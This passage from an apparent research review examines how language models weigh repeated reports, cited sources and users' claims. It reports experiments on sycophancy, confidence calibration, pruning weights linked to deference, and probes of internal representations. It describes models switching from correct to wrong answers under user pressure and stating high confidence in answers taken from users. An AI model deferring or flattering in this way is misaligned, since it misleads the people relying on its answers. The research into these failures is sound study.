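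These models did respond to their partner's record. Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in what had happened or in how the partner worked, and in every pair Sonnet 5 changed its choice when it should have and otherwise kept it. Its choices moved in the right direction but were too cautious to begin with, so both choices in a pair were the best available only 86% of the time. For example, Sonnet 5 bought a performance contract after a partner succeeded, when the basic one was enough, and a full guarantee after a partner failed, when the performance contract was enough.

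### Repetition as false corroboration

Copies of a report add no evidence to the original, but many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and each report is right 65% of the time. Three independent reports that agree should raise confidence to 86%, but three copies of one report should raise it only to 65%. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate that three agreeing reports whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, which would raise confidence to 74%.

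*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles had a near-copy at another outlet, usually because the outlets used the same news agency, had the same owner or shared syndicated content. The paper then asked four models whether each of 80 false claims about invented people was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

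| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

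The models could not have identified the claims as false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The informative comparison is between one report and three copies of it, and the copies had a very large effect on Llama and phi4. Some increase is defensible, because three outlets chose to publish the story and might have checked it, but a note identifying all three as reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either model.

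Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly to the note, perhaps too strongly. It accepted 64% of claims with one report but none with three copies and the note, although three copies of a report are at least as good evidence as the report alone. When Metales and colleagues allowed "Unsure" as an answer, Pro behaved more reasonably. It accepted 11% of claims with one report and was unsure about the rest, and it was unsure about every claim with the note.

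Repetition can even outweigh a model's preference for certain sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or thing, each attributed to an invented source. Most of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. But when the researchers included the social media account's table twice, all 13 switched to its version. The probability of its answer rose by an average of 30 percentage points, almost as much as when the second copy was attributed to a different account (34 points). Attributing a single copy to two accounts changed the probability by only 6 points. The number of times the text appeared mattered much more than the number of sources behind it.

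Learn2Discern found only tiny effects by comparison, perhaps because ranking news sites is harder than choosing between a government agency and an anonymous account, and because the sources in *Whose Facts Win?* contradicted each other directly. Both studies found that popular sources had more influence. Kawada and Kellis found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing in the prompt confirms where the evidence came from.

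People also rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists first demonstrated in 1977 and call the illusory truth effect. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 people with 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. Both groups rated statements as truer if they had already rated them for another quality, such as how interesting they were. Seeing a statement earlier had no such effect on ratings of its interest, importance or sentiment.

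Not all newer models share this pattern. For *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) collected 336,000 ratings from four models role-playing a social media user. Each model read five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed, and then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the repeated statements scored than the new ones.

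| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings, as in the illusory truth effect. It raised Qwen's importance ratings even more than its truth ratings, which Bouleimen and colleagues attribute to mere exposure, the tendency to rate familiar things more highly in general. Llama rated repeated statements slightly truer but lower on everything else. Repetition had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings, but lowered the model's ratings of how interesting statements were.

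The experiment compared statements that appeared five times with statements that had not appeared at all, so it does not show whether the second to fifth appearances added anything to the first. The models had also responded to the repeated post as they scrolled, and could have been keeping their ratings consistent with an earlier comment or decision to share it. Gemma might even have been imitating a human bias, since the models were playing human users. These possibilities make it less certain that the same models would be swayed by duplicates in search results, though none of them would make repetition a good reason for a higher truth rating.

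The strongest recent models can account for shared sources almost perfectly when the prompt supplies all the numbers. Shao and colleagues gave four models puzzles with two sources and three reports from each, and stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were. They also tested an instruction to count only the first report from each source. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction exactly, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044. Following the rule exactly produces an error of 0.044, so their error without the instruction must have been close to zero. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse. When the extra reports were pure copies, the instruction lowered its mean squared error by 0.030, so its typical error without the instruction was at least 17 percentage points.

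Outside such puzzles, a model usually has to infer which reports share a source, and their wording may not reveal this. When Metales and colleagues had three language models paraphrase 200 news articles each, a standard program for finding near-copies did not link any of the 600 paraphrases to its original.

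## How models treat a document's claim and a user's claim

Recent models follow a false claim more often when it seems to come from a textbook or an expert than when it comes from the user. Deference to users therefore looks like part of a wider tendency to accept what the prompt contains. But the best evidence for this is about how often models change their answers rather than how confident they are afterwards. Most of what researchers know about how users affect a model's confidence comes from older models.

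### One wrong claim from several sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two GPT-5.6 models (Terra and Luna) on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions that usually have ten options. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, and counted how often the model switched to that option. They used the most plausible wrong option according to another model, Llama-3.3-70B, which made the claim more convincing than a random error.

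In one version, the user wrote "I believe the answer is" followed by the wrong answer. In others, the user attributed that answer to a friend or "someone else", to a professor, to a standard textbook, or to two independent experts who agreed. In the last version, the wrong answer came from a lookup tool that the model called instead of from the user.

Every kind of source changed some answers. Credible sources changed far more than the user did, and the user changed slightly more than the friend or "someone else". The lookup tool was especially influential. Most models adopted an answer nearly as often when the user said a tool had returned it as when the tool returned it directly, so the tool's influence came mainly from the apparent quality of the evidence and only partly from how the answer reached the model.

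These results show that models also defer to claims that users don't state as their own beliefs. The results don't fully separate the effect of a document's claim from that of a user's claim, because a user who quotes a professor may seem to agree with them. The lookup tool is the cleanest comparison, since the user never mentions its answer.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate how much more a user's opinion sways a model than a third party's does. They asked models for the probability of an outcome with no opinion in the prompt, after an unnamed third party had predicted it, and after the user had predicted it. The difference between the last two probabilities, in log-odds, measures the user's extra influence. They report robust evidence of sycophantic shifts in three tasks: forecasting how conversations end, judging whether actions are moral, and judging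 whether they are acceptable in a given country. They expect the third party's opinion to hint at the user's own, in which case subtracting its effect would remove some sycophancy along with the opinion's influence as evidence.

*BASIL* also compares each model's answer with the probability that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 40% chance, and thinks a piece of evidence is 60% likely if the outcome will happen and 20% likely if it won't. After seeing the evidence, it should raise that chance to (0.6 × 0.4)/(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 67%. If it says 67% on its own and 80% after the user agrees, the extra 13 points count as error. This standard gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, so it is stricter than the Bayesian benchmark for testimony, under which an informed user's opinion should move the model somewhat.

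### Stated track records and direct conflict

In their second test, Shapira and colleagues told the models that an independent source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted its answer more often as the stated accuracy rose, so they were responding to the source's reliability and not just copying whatever answer the prompt contained. The small models that were given a predictor's accuracy mostly did not respond to it in this way.

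The test does not show whether the models responded by the right amount. On a ten-option question, a source that is right 20% of the time does twice as well as chance. If its errors are spread evenly, its endorsement multiplies the odds on an option by 2.25, compared with 9 for the 50% source and 81 for the 90% source. A model that gives its own answer 90% and the endorsed option 5% should therefore switch only for the 90% source, though a less certain model should switch more readily. All three multipliers should be lower in this test because the endorsed options were tempting mistakes, which a source would probably pick more often than other wrong options.

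The third test presented conflicting answers from a source and the user. For example, a prompt might report that a university professor says the answer is B while the user believes it is D, when both are wrong. Each pair of options appeared twice, with the professor's and the user's answers swapped the second time. When the models changed their answers, they switched to the more credible source's answer more often than to the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

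If the model's answers were mainly meant to please the user, it should have sided with the user. The result therefore rules out the idea that the model generally favors the user's view, but the test compared a credentialed source with an unsupported opinion. Testing the user's claim against an anonymous friend's would show whether the model favors the user when neither side offers any support.

The main patterns also held when the model answered first and the user then replied "Are you sure?" and made the claim. But adoption of the same wrong answer to the same question had a correlation of only 0.49 between the two formats, so a model that resists a claim in the original question may still accept it when the user challenges its answer.

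### An answer the user will never see

The fourth test varied the audience. One version of the prompt told the model that the user would see its answer and could respond. The other told it that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false claim increased how often the model adopted the wrong answer by about the same amount in both versions.

Shapira and colleagues checked whether this happened because the models ignored the instructions. They asked the models who would receive the answer and what would determine the score. They also gave the models a second decision alongside the factual question. A model could choose RELAY, which might earn 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, or SAFE, which earned 0.4 points either way, so RELAY was the better choice only when the user received the response. In other versions, SAFE always earned more,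 to detect models that chose RELAY whenever the user was present. The models correctly identified the audience and used that information when it affected the score.

This is good evidence that the models were not deliberately agreeing to please the user, but it does not rule out a tendency to agree that they learned in training. Both versions also told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness, which may have weakened any tendency to please even when the user was watching. A third version, in which the score depended on the user's satisfaction, would show how far the models can shift towards pleasing the user.

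### Models that resist users also resist good sources

If deference to users is part of a general tendency to update, a model that resists users should also resist other sources. Shapira and colleagues compared responses to users and to other sources in the four recent models and in two small open ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the user or source gave the right one.

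Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, so Opus would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone. Opus also adopted claims from a credible source less often, 27% of the time compared with 98% for Sonnet. Among the other models too, those that deferred more to users also deferred more to sources.

These rates combine true and false claims, but they still limit what the rate for each could be. If true and false claims count equally, Opus accepted at most 54% of the credible sources' correct answers, even if it rejected every false one. Sonnet accepted at least 96% of their false answers. Who was speaking did affect Sonnet, whose adoption rate was 20 points higher for credible sources than for users. The difference for Opus was 6 points. A test that scored true and false claims separately would show whether Opus rejected mostly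 false claims or rejected true and false claims alike.

Shapira and colleagues' attempts to reduce sycophancy lowered the models' adoption of the source's position as well as the user's. They tried two system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation. One asked the model to consider whether the user's claims were correct before agreeing. The other told it to treat those claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer merely because the user pushed back. In the two open models, they also tried activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it reads the prompt. The drops in adoption of the user's and the source's positions had a correlation of 0.87 in the recent models and 0.90 in the open ones.

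The system prompts mention only the user, so their effect on other sources supports the idea of a shared process. But something more ordinary could explain part of this effect. When a user writes that a textbook gives the answer as C, the user is also making a claim, and a model told to treat the user's claims as hypotheses has reason to doubt it. Results for the lookup tool alone would avoid this problem. An experiment that removed selected weights from the two open models gives separate evidence of a shared process.

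Another possibility is that some models are more confident in their first answers, so they change them less often when either a user or a textbook contradicts them, even if they give each source as much weight as other models do.

Shapira and colleagues accept that this could explain the differences between models, but argue that it can't explain the effect of an intervention on a single model, because the model's initial firmness stays the same. This assumes that the intervention doesn't change how firmly the model holds its answers, but an instruction not to change them may do so. Measuring the probability of each option with and without the system prompt would show whether it does.

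### From adopted answers to confidence

The experiments on the four recent models measured whether the models adopted a claim, not how confident they said they were. The models returned only the letter of their answer, so Sonnet might have been 55% or 95% sure of the answers it took from a textbook.

Shapira and colleagues measured token-level confidence in the two open models, using easier questions with four or five options. The table shows the average change in log-odds after a claim. The first two rows show the gain for the answer the claim named, and the last two show the loss for the answer the claim questioned.

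| Claim | Llama, from user | Llama, from reliable source | Qwen, from user | Qwen, from reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right answer | 5.91 | 6.14 | 19.06 | 24.86 |
| Names a wrong answer | 5.59 | 6.49 | 16.37 | 24.97 |
| Doubts a wrong answer | 1.59 | 1.84 | 11.71 | 17.20 |
| Doubts the right answer | 3.33 | 4.24 | 14.05 | 22.61 |

A user's wrong suggestion multiplied Llama's odds on that answer by about 270. On a four-option question, the Bayesian benchmark justifies a shift this large only if the user is right about 99% of the time. Users' claims also moved Llama almost as much as claims from reliable sources. For wrong answers, reliable sources raised the log-odds by only 0.90 more than users did, whereas a source that is right 95% of the time should raise them by 2.9 more than one that is right half the time.

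Qwen distinguished more sharply between users and sources, but its shifts were too large for any realistic source to justify. This may be partly because Qwen tends to put nearly all the probability on one letter, which makes any change of answer look very large on the log-odds scale.

### Users who claim to be experts

In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni measured token-level confidence in a wider range of models. They asked 22 models 1,302 four-option questions, then repeated each question with a claim from a supposed expert. On medical questions, for example, the user claimed to be an experienced physician and was confident that a particular option was correct. That option was always chosen at random from the wrong ones.

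The table shows six of the models. The second column is calculated from *PARROT*'s counts of each response type. The last two columns show average changes in percentage points across all questions.

| Model | Followed the user's wrong answer | Switched to it from the right answer | Confidence in the right answer | Confidence in the user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 94% | 92% | −33 | +65 |
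| GPT-4 | 80% | 74% | −51 | +69 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 44% | 37% | −17 | +31 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 7% | −5 | +6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 3% | −1 | +2 |
| Grok 4 Fast (reasoning) | 8% | 4% | −3 | +4 |

The first column counts any answer that matches the user's, including wrong answers the model had already given. This makes the strongest models look more deferential than they were. GPT-5's answer matched the user's on 47 questions (3.6%), but it had already given the same answer on 35 of those. It switched to the user's answer on only 7 of the 1,201 questions it had first answered correctly.

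After the user's claim, GPT-4 was wrong more often and highly confident in its wrong answers. Its average confidence was 94.8% in the answers it took from the user, compared with 86.9% in its correct answers. When it switched from a correct answer to the user's, its confidence in the user's answer rose by 92 percentage points. Even on the most generous assumption about its starting confidence, a rise that large multiplies the odds by about 550. The user would have to be right more than 99% of the time to justify it.

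Some of this may be confidence about what to write rather than about what is true. *PARROT*'s prompt asked for an explanation and a final answer. In one example, GPT-4 told a supposed mathematics professor that it would defer to their judgement, then gave the professor's wrong answer. If the explanation comes first, the final letter is almost certain to match it, however likely the model would have said that answer was to be correct.

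*PARROT* also reports that GPT-4's expected calibration error fell from 0.102 to 0.044 on the questions where it switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one. This can't be calibration error in the usual sense, because all of the new answers were wrong, so the error should equal the model's average confidence in them, which was above 90%. The average changes in confidence are easier to interpret, although they are missing for several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

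At the other extreme, GPT-4.1 barely changed its confidence. Çelebi and colleagues treat this as robustness, and on these questions it was, because the user claiming expertise was always wrong. But suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer and a real expert who is right 80% of the time picks a different one. If the rest of the model's probability is spread evenly, its confidence should fall to about 66%. Keeping its confidence nearly unchanged is reasonable only if the model has good grounds to doubt the user's expertise or is almost certain of its own answer.

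Sonnet 5 adopted users' claims 78% of the time. Some of those claims were correct, but it must still have adopted at least 56% of the false ones. In *PARROT*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a right answer for the user's on only about 6% of questions. The gap may reflect differences in both the models and the tests. *PARROT* used easier questions and random wrong options, and let models explain themselves. When Çelebi and colleagues gave three models 100 harder questions without answer options, GPT-5 followed the user 14% of the time and GPT-4.1 27%. Neither *PARROT* nor the Sonnet 5 test gives a rate of sycophancy that would hold across questions and formats.

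### Whether confidence still predicts accuracy

A model's confidence may still help separate right answers from wrong ones after a user's suggestion has changed it. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025) tested this in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, using open models with at least 7 billion parameters. The models forecast the outcomes of 800 unfinished conversations, such as whether both sides would be satisfied with a negotiation, and answered 3,900 difficult questions. The researchers recorded both stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, and token-level confidence, then fitted a curve to turn each into a probability of being right.

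They judged these probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. An answer given a probability of 70% scores 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong.

Brier scores mostly improved (fell) when users made suggestions. On the forecasting task, when every suggestion was wrong, the score fell by 0.04 for stated confidence and by 0.10 for token-level confidence. When every suggestion was right, it fell by about 0.13 for both. On the question-answering task, the token-level score hardly changed with wrong suggestions and fell by 0.10 with right ones.

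This does not mean that the models became better at judging their own answers. Sicilia and colleagues explain that when a model follows the user, its accuracy becomes more uniform and so easier to predict. Llama 3.1 8B's forecasts were right 62% of the time without suggestions and 17% of the time when the user was always wrong. Giving every answer a 62% chance of being right in the first case scores 0.24, and giving every answer a 17% chance in the second scores 0.14. The score improves even though neither guess distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

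The fitted curve can also hide inflation. The researchers refitted it for each share of correct suggestions, so it could partly correct a general rise in the models' raw confidence. The study therefore shows that confidence can remain useful after adjustment, but it doesn't show whether a user's suggestion raises the confidence a model reports.

Some users in the study also said how sure they were. When all suggestions were wrong, Qwen2 72B's forecasting accuracy fell by 20 points if the user claimed to be about 80% sure and by 17 points if the user claimed to be about 20% sure. Llama's fell by 49 and 48 points. Each forecast had only two possible outcomes, so someone who is literally 20% sure of one thinks the other is four times as likely. People who say they are 20% sure usually mean that they are making a weak guess, but a weak guess should still have influenced the models much less than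 a confident one.

Sicilia and colleagues then let the fitted curve depend on whether the user had made a suggestion and how sure the user claimed to be. With this change, token-level confidence predicted more of the variation in correctness on the question-answering task. The share rose from 2% to 13% when users were always right, and from 6.5% to 7.3% when they were always wrong. The same confidence score can therefore mean something different after a user's suggestion, as it did in *ClashEval* after a document. Much of the gain may come from knowing that answers are more accurate when a reliable user has suggested one.

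A person reading the answer would struggle to make this adjustment unaided. In a small sample of Qwen2's written explanations, half of which followed a wrong suggestion, only 1.5% mentioned relying on what the user had said.

### Agreement after text about someone else

A model can also agree with a user more when the added text contains no opinion. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

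In one condition, Jain and colleagues put a long series of unrelated conversations before the question. ChatGPT wrote these conversations, which were mostly about facts and writing tasks and contained nothing about the user. Their length matched that of real chat histories from 38 students, which averaged about 34,000 tokens. Compared with no added text, the share of sycophantic responses rose by 15 percentage points from 61% for Llama 4 Scout, by 9 points from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 5 points from 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

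The students' real histories raised the rates by similar amounts for Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini (12 and 4 points) and by more for Llama (25 points). Short user profiles had a much larger effect on some models, raising Gemini's rate by 45 points, but they came with instructions to personalise the response. Neither the histories nor the profiles significantly changed GPT-5.1's rate.

Overweighted updating can't easily explain why the unrelated conversations had an effect, because they made no claim about the conflict. Shomik Jain, the lead researcher, suggested to MIT News that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. However, the researchers did not vary length separately. The conversations also showed an assistant obligingly answering one request after another, and the models may have continued in the same manner. Testing the models with a passage of Shakespeare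 of the same length would help separate these explanations.

The measure also counts a failure to criticise as agreement. A long prompt might make a model's advice vaguer and less critical without making the model more sycophantic. Llama's result is especially uncertain because it produced nonsense after 55% of the unrelated contexts, which Jain and colleagues excluded. The experiment measured advice on personal conduct, not belief in a factual claim, and did not record the models' confidence.

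## What inside the model, and in its training, produces the deference

System prompts that discourage sycophancy also make models less responsive to experts and textbooks, but this may be because such prompts make a model less likely to change its answers. To avoid this problem, Shapira and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. They identified the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that contribute to deference to users, set them to zero, and checked whether the model still responded to other sources.

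### Removing the weights that support sycophancy

For both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers collected 512 examples in which a user's remark made the model abandon a right answer. The user named a wrong option in half of them and only doubted the right one in the rest.

They then gave each weight a pruning score, which estimates how much less likely those replies would be without it. Let ℓ be the negative logarithm of a reply's probability. Setting a weight w to zero changes ℓ by approximately

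−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

where ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which ℓ changes as w increases. If w is 0.5 and ∂ℓ/∂w is −0.2, removing the weight should raise ℓ by 0.1, which makes the reply about 10% less likely. The pruning score is the average of this change over the 512 examples.

A weight with a high pruning score may also be essential for answering questions at all, in which case removing it would reduce sycophancy only by damaging the model. Each weight therefore has a preservation score too, calculated from 256 factual questions with no user opinion and 256 general instructions. This score averages the size of the predicted change, regardless of direction, because the aim is to leave ordinary replies unchanged. In each part of the network, Shapira and colleagues protected the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores. They then zeroed the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest pruning scores,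 or about one weight in ten million.

The table shows how often each model gave in to the user on questions that the researchers had not used to choose the weights.

| What the user does | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a belief or a doubt | 57% | 38% | 51% | 29% |
| Says they want a particular answer | 58% | 39% | 74% | 36% |
| Pushes back after the model answers | 85% | 49% | 38% | 15% |
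| Gives an argument for a wrong answer | 90% | 55% | 72% | 46% |

Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same parts of the network had almost no effect. The targeted pruning left general ability mostly intact. Neither model lost more than 4 percentage points on any of 12 tests of reading, knowledge, coding and learning from examples. The largest losses were Qwen's, on a coding test (41% to 37%) and on the exam questions in MMLU (68% to 64%).

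The pruned models also responded less to credible sources, even though no such source appeared in the examples used to choose the weights. The next table shows how much pruning reduced the average shift in log-odds after each kind of claim.

| Claim | Llama, from user | Llama, from reliable source | Qwen, from user | Qwen, from reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right answer | 50% | 53% | 30% | 25% |
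| Names a wrong answer | 35% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| Doubts a wrong answer | 17% | 15% | 35% | 34% |
| Doubts the right answer | 11% | 13% | 39% | 41% |

The shifts for reliable sources shrank about as much as the shifts for users. They should have stayed the same if the weights only made the model try to please the user. Helpful corrections lost influence along with misleading claims, and in Llama, a claim that named the right answer lost more of its influence than one that named a wrong answer.

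This is better evidence than the system-prompt experiments that models give a user's suggestion too much weight. If pruning had only made the model firmer in its first answers, the model would switch less often, but its log-odds could still shift as much as before. If pruning had only made its probabilities less extreme, the shifts would be smaller, but the model would switch just as often. Both the shifts and the switching fell, so neither change alone can explain the result. Even after pruning, a user's wrong suggestion still multiplied Llama's odds on that answer by about 38, which on a four-option question would be justified only if the user were right about 93% of the time.

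The result in the second row of the first table is harder to explain as overweighted evidence. A user who writes "I'd be pleased if you said B" has given no reason to think B is right, yet Qwen followed such wishes more often than stated beliefs. Approval-seeking explains this easily, though a model might also treat "Please let it be B" as an instruction. Pruning halved the effect in Qwen, although none of the examples used to compute the pruning scores contained a wish. The pruned weights may therefore support a tendency to choose whichever answer the prompt favours, with or without evidence for it.

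### How far users' and sources' claims share weights

Shapira and colleagues also repeated the procedure with claims from reliable sources and no user opinion in the prompt, again taking the top 1,000 weights. Of these, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama were also in the set chosen for sycophancy. Two random sets of 1,000 would almost never have even one weight in common.

When the researchers reran the sycophancy selection with new samples of examples, the selected weights overlapped by an average of 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama. The weights selected for deferring to users and those selected for deferring to sources overlap a little under half as much. Weights selected for recalling facts, with no claim in the prompt, overlapped with the sycophancy set by only about 1%, so the weights shared between users and sources are not simply those needed to answer any factual question.

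The overlap shows that some weights matter both for deferring to users and for accepting what sources say. It doesn't show that the two are a single process, because a weight can take part in several unrelated computations. Most of the selected weights also differ between the two, and by more than they differ between reruns of the same selection. Some of this difference may come from the prompts' wording, such as "I believe" in one set and "A textbook states" in the other, but some could come from a separate tendency to please the user.

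The overlap may also exaggerate what the two have in common. Both sets of prompts contain a multiple-choice question and a remark about one of the options, while the questions in the factual-recall control have no options. Weights that help a model repeat an option mentioned in the prompt could therefore be part of the overlap without having anything to do with trust. In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of claims that named an answer much more than the effect of claims that only doubted one, which fits this explanation. But both pruned models could still learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt, which is evidence against it because that task also requires repeating something they had read. A better control would mention an option without endorsing it, for example by remarking that B is the longest.

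Pruning had no consistent effect on flattery. The average positivity of the models' feedback on users' work went from 49 to 50 in Llama and from 42 to 48 in Qwen.

### What a model represents about method and numbers

The pruning experiment shows that models have a general tendency to accept claims, but it doesn't show which features of a source strengthen that tendency. Pradhan and Goley looked for those features in Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think as the models read the workplace threads with four disagreeing sources.

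They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's internal activity. For each probe, they averaged the activity at the end of the prompt separately for two kinds of example, such as sources with a suitable method and sources with misapplied jargon. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the probe scores a new example by how far its activity lies along that direction. They trained each probe on one subject, such as customer retention, and tested it on another, such as disease prevalence, because a probe that had learned only one subject's vocabulary should fail on the other.

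The probe for method passed this test, with an average AUROC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. It was detecting more than technical language. The misapplied jargon was denser than the suitable description in two subjects but sparser in the third, so a classifier based only on jargon density did worse than chance across subjects. When Pradhan and Goley removed the effect of density, the probe's AUROC was still about 0.9 in both models. The models seem to represent something like whether the method suits the question.

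The probe for numbers performed near chance at separating valid statistics from impossible ones with the same description of the method. Its average AUROC was 0.52 in Qwen and 0.56 in OLMo, and a more flexible probe did no better. When the models saw a claim alone, with a request to review it, the corresponding scores were 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models can represent whether numbers are valid, but that this signal falls to chance when the models combine sources.

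The scores for isolated claims ignore the direction of a probe's errors, so a probe that always ranks valid statistics as impossible and impossible ones as valid gets a perfect score. Probes trained on disease prevalence reversed the rankings in this way when tested on the other two subjects. If we count reversed rankings as failures, the average scores fall to about 0.40 in Qwen and 0.46 in OLMo, slightly worse than guessing.

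The reversal may come from how the researchers made the statistics impossible. They narrowed a confidence interval for retention and lowered a p-value for advertising, but raised a correlation for disease prevalence from 0.71 to 0.97. A probe that responded to features such as very small numbers would transfer between the first two subjects and reverse on the third. These results don't show that the models can detect impossible statistics in general, even in isolated claims.

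The information also remains when a model combines sources. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested on retention threads identified the impossible interval almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. The model's activity reflected which interval was in the prompt, but in a form that did not carry over to other subjects.

Probes show what a model represents but not whether that information affects its estimate. To test this, Pradhan and Goley added random noise to the model's representation of the source's description, which changed the estimate. They then restored the original activity at one layer and one group of words at a time, and measured how much of the original estimate came back. In Qwen's early layers, restoring the description brought back much of it, so the description does influence the estimate. The pattern was nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics. In a separate analysis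 of the network's components, misapplied jargon reduced a source's influence, but no component made a comparable correction for impossible numbers.

These results favour the surface-credibility explanation. In the noise experiment, the models had to give an estimate immediately, without reasoning first. Reasoning is unlikely to fix the problem, though, because impossible statistics influenced models about equally with reasoning on and off.

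### Where high stated confidence comes from

The factors that influence a model's answer may differ from those that influence the confidence it then states. *Wired for Overconfidence* examines the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered a factual question and then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. In cases where a model was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer in the transcript with the right one and asked for the rating again. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured high numbers (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30).

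In many cases, inserting the right answer sharply lowered the model's confidence. The researchers used these cases to find the parts of the network that had kept confidence high. These parts were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same across different sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74–79% of the preference for high numbers.

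These parts respond little to whether an answer is right. In one example, Qwen had wrongly given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect". When the researchers replaced wrong answers like this one with the right answer ("politician"), average confidence fell by 8.5 points on their scale. It fell by 8.2 points with another wording of the right answer ("political leader"), 7.7 with a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and 8.7 with an unrelated phrase ("board game"). All four drops were about the same, which suggests that the model had been confident in its answer because it had chosen that answer.

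This description doesn't apply to the whole network. In a second group of cases, inserting the right answer raised the model's confidence, and none of the ten most important parts in those cases were among the original ten. Some of the network may therefore respond to whether an answer is correct, unlike the parts behind overconfident mistakes.

When the researchers weakened the ten most important parts, calibration improved. On PopQA, the expected calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. Some of Llama's improvement probably came from lowering every confidence rating, because a milder adjustment gave a worse calibration error (0.06) but a better Brier score. Even so, the change shows that these parts affect the confidence the model reports.

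The experiments don't show how these parts respond to passages or to claims from other sources, since the prompts contained neither. The parts do respond to replaced answers, so at least one kind of text in the context affects them. If they mainly track whether an answer is the model's own choice, a passage could affect them by changing that choice. A model that reads that Manchester United plays at Wembley and adopts that answer might be as confident in it as it would have been in Old Trafford. This would explain why models state about the same confidence after true and false versions of a passage, but not why Shakespeare raises a model's confidence in reasoning that stays the same.

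One way to test this would be to ask the model for its confidence in a fixed answer, with and without a passage in the prompt, and record the activity of these parts each time. Researchers could then copy the activity from the run with the passage into the run without it. If stated confidence rose, the passage would be acting through the same parts; if not, text would have to raise confidence in some other way.

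The result is compatible with all four explanations of deference, because it concerns what happens after the model has selected an answer. But it does suggest more plausibly that text could change stated confidence without changing token-level confidence. Of the ten parts of Qwen that mattered most for stated confidence, only three were also among the ten that mattered most for producing the answer.

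### What the stages of training add

The same behaviour could come from several kinds of training. Pradhan and Goley could compare them because the developers of OLMo 3 released versions from successive stages. The first version learned to imitate example replies, the second also learned from preferences between pairs of replies, and two later ones learned from rewards for answers that a program can check.

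A source's influence, as measured by the source preference index, differed by 0.02 between valid and impossible statistics after both the first stage and preference training, and by 0.05 and 0.06 in the last two versions. The model's tendency to discount misapplied methods was already large after the first stage (0.44) and ended at 0.61.

Preference training therefore did not create the model's tendency to accept the numbers it is given, which is evidence against approval-seeking as the source. This result fits Pradhan and Goley's suggestion that models learn from published text to rely on analytical writing, but it would also fit training on example replies that accept the supplied figures. Testing the model before it was trained on any example replies would help separate these possibilities. Pradhan and Goley think rewards for checkable answers don't help because they train a model to reason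 from the numbers it is given, not to question them.

### How rewarding agreement could create deference

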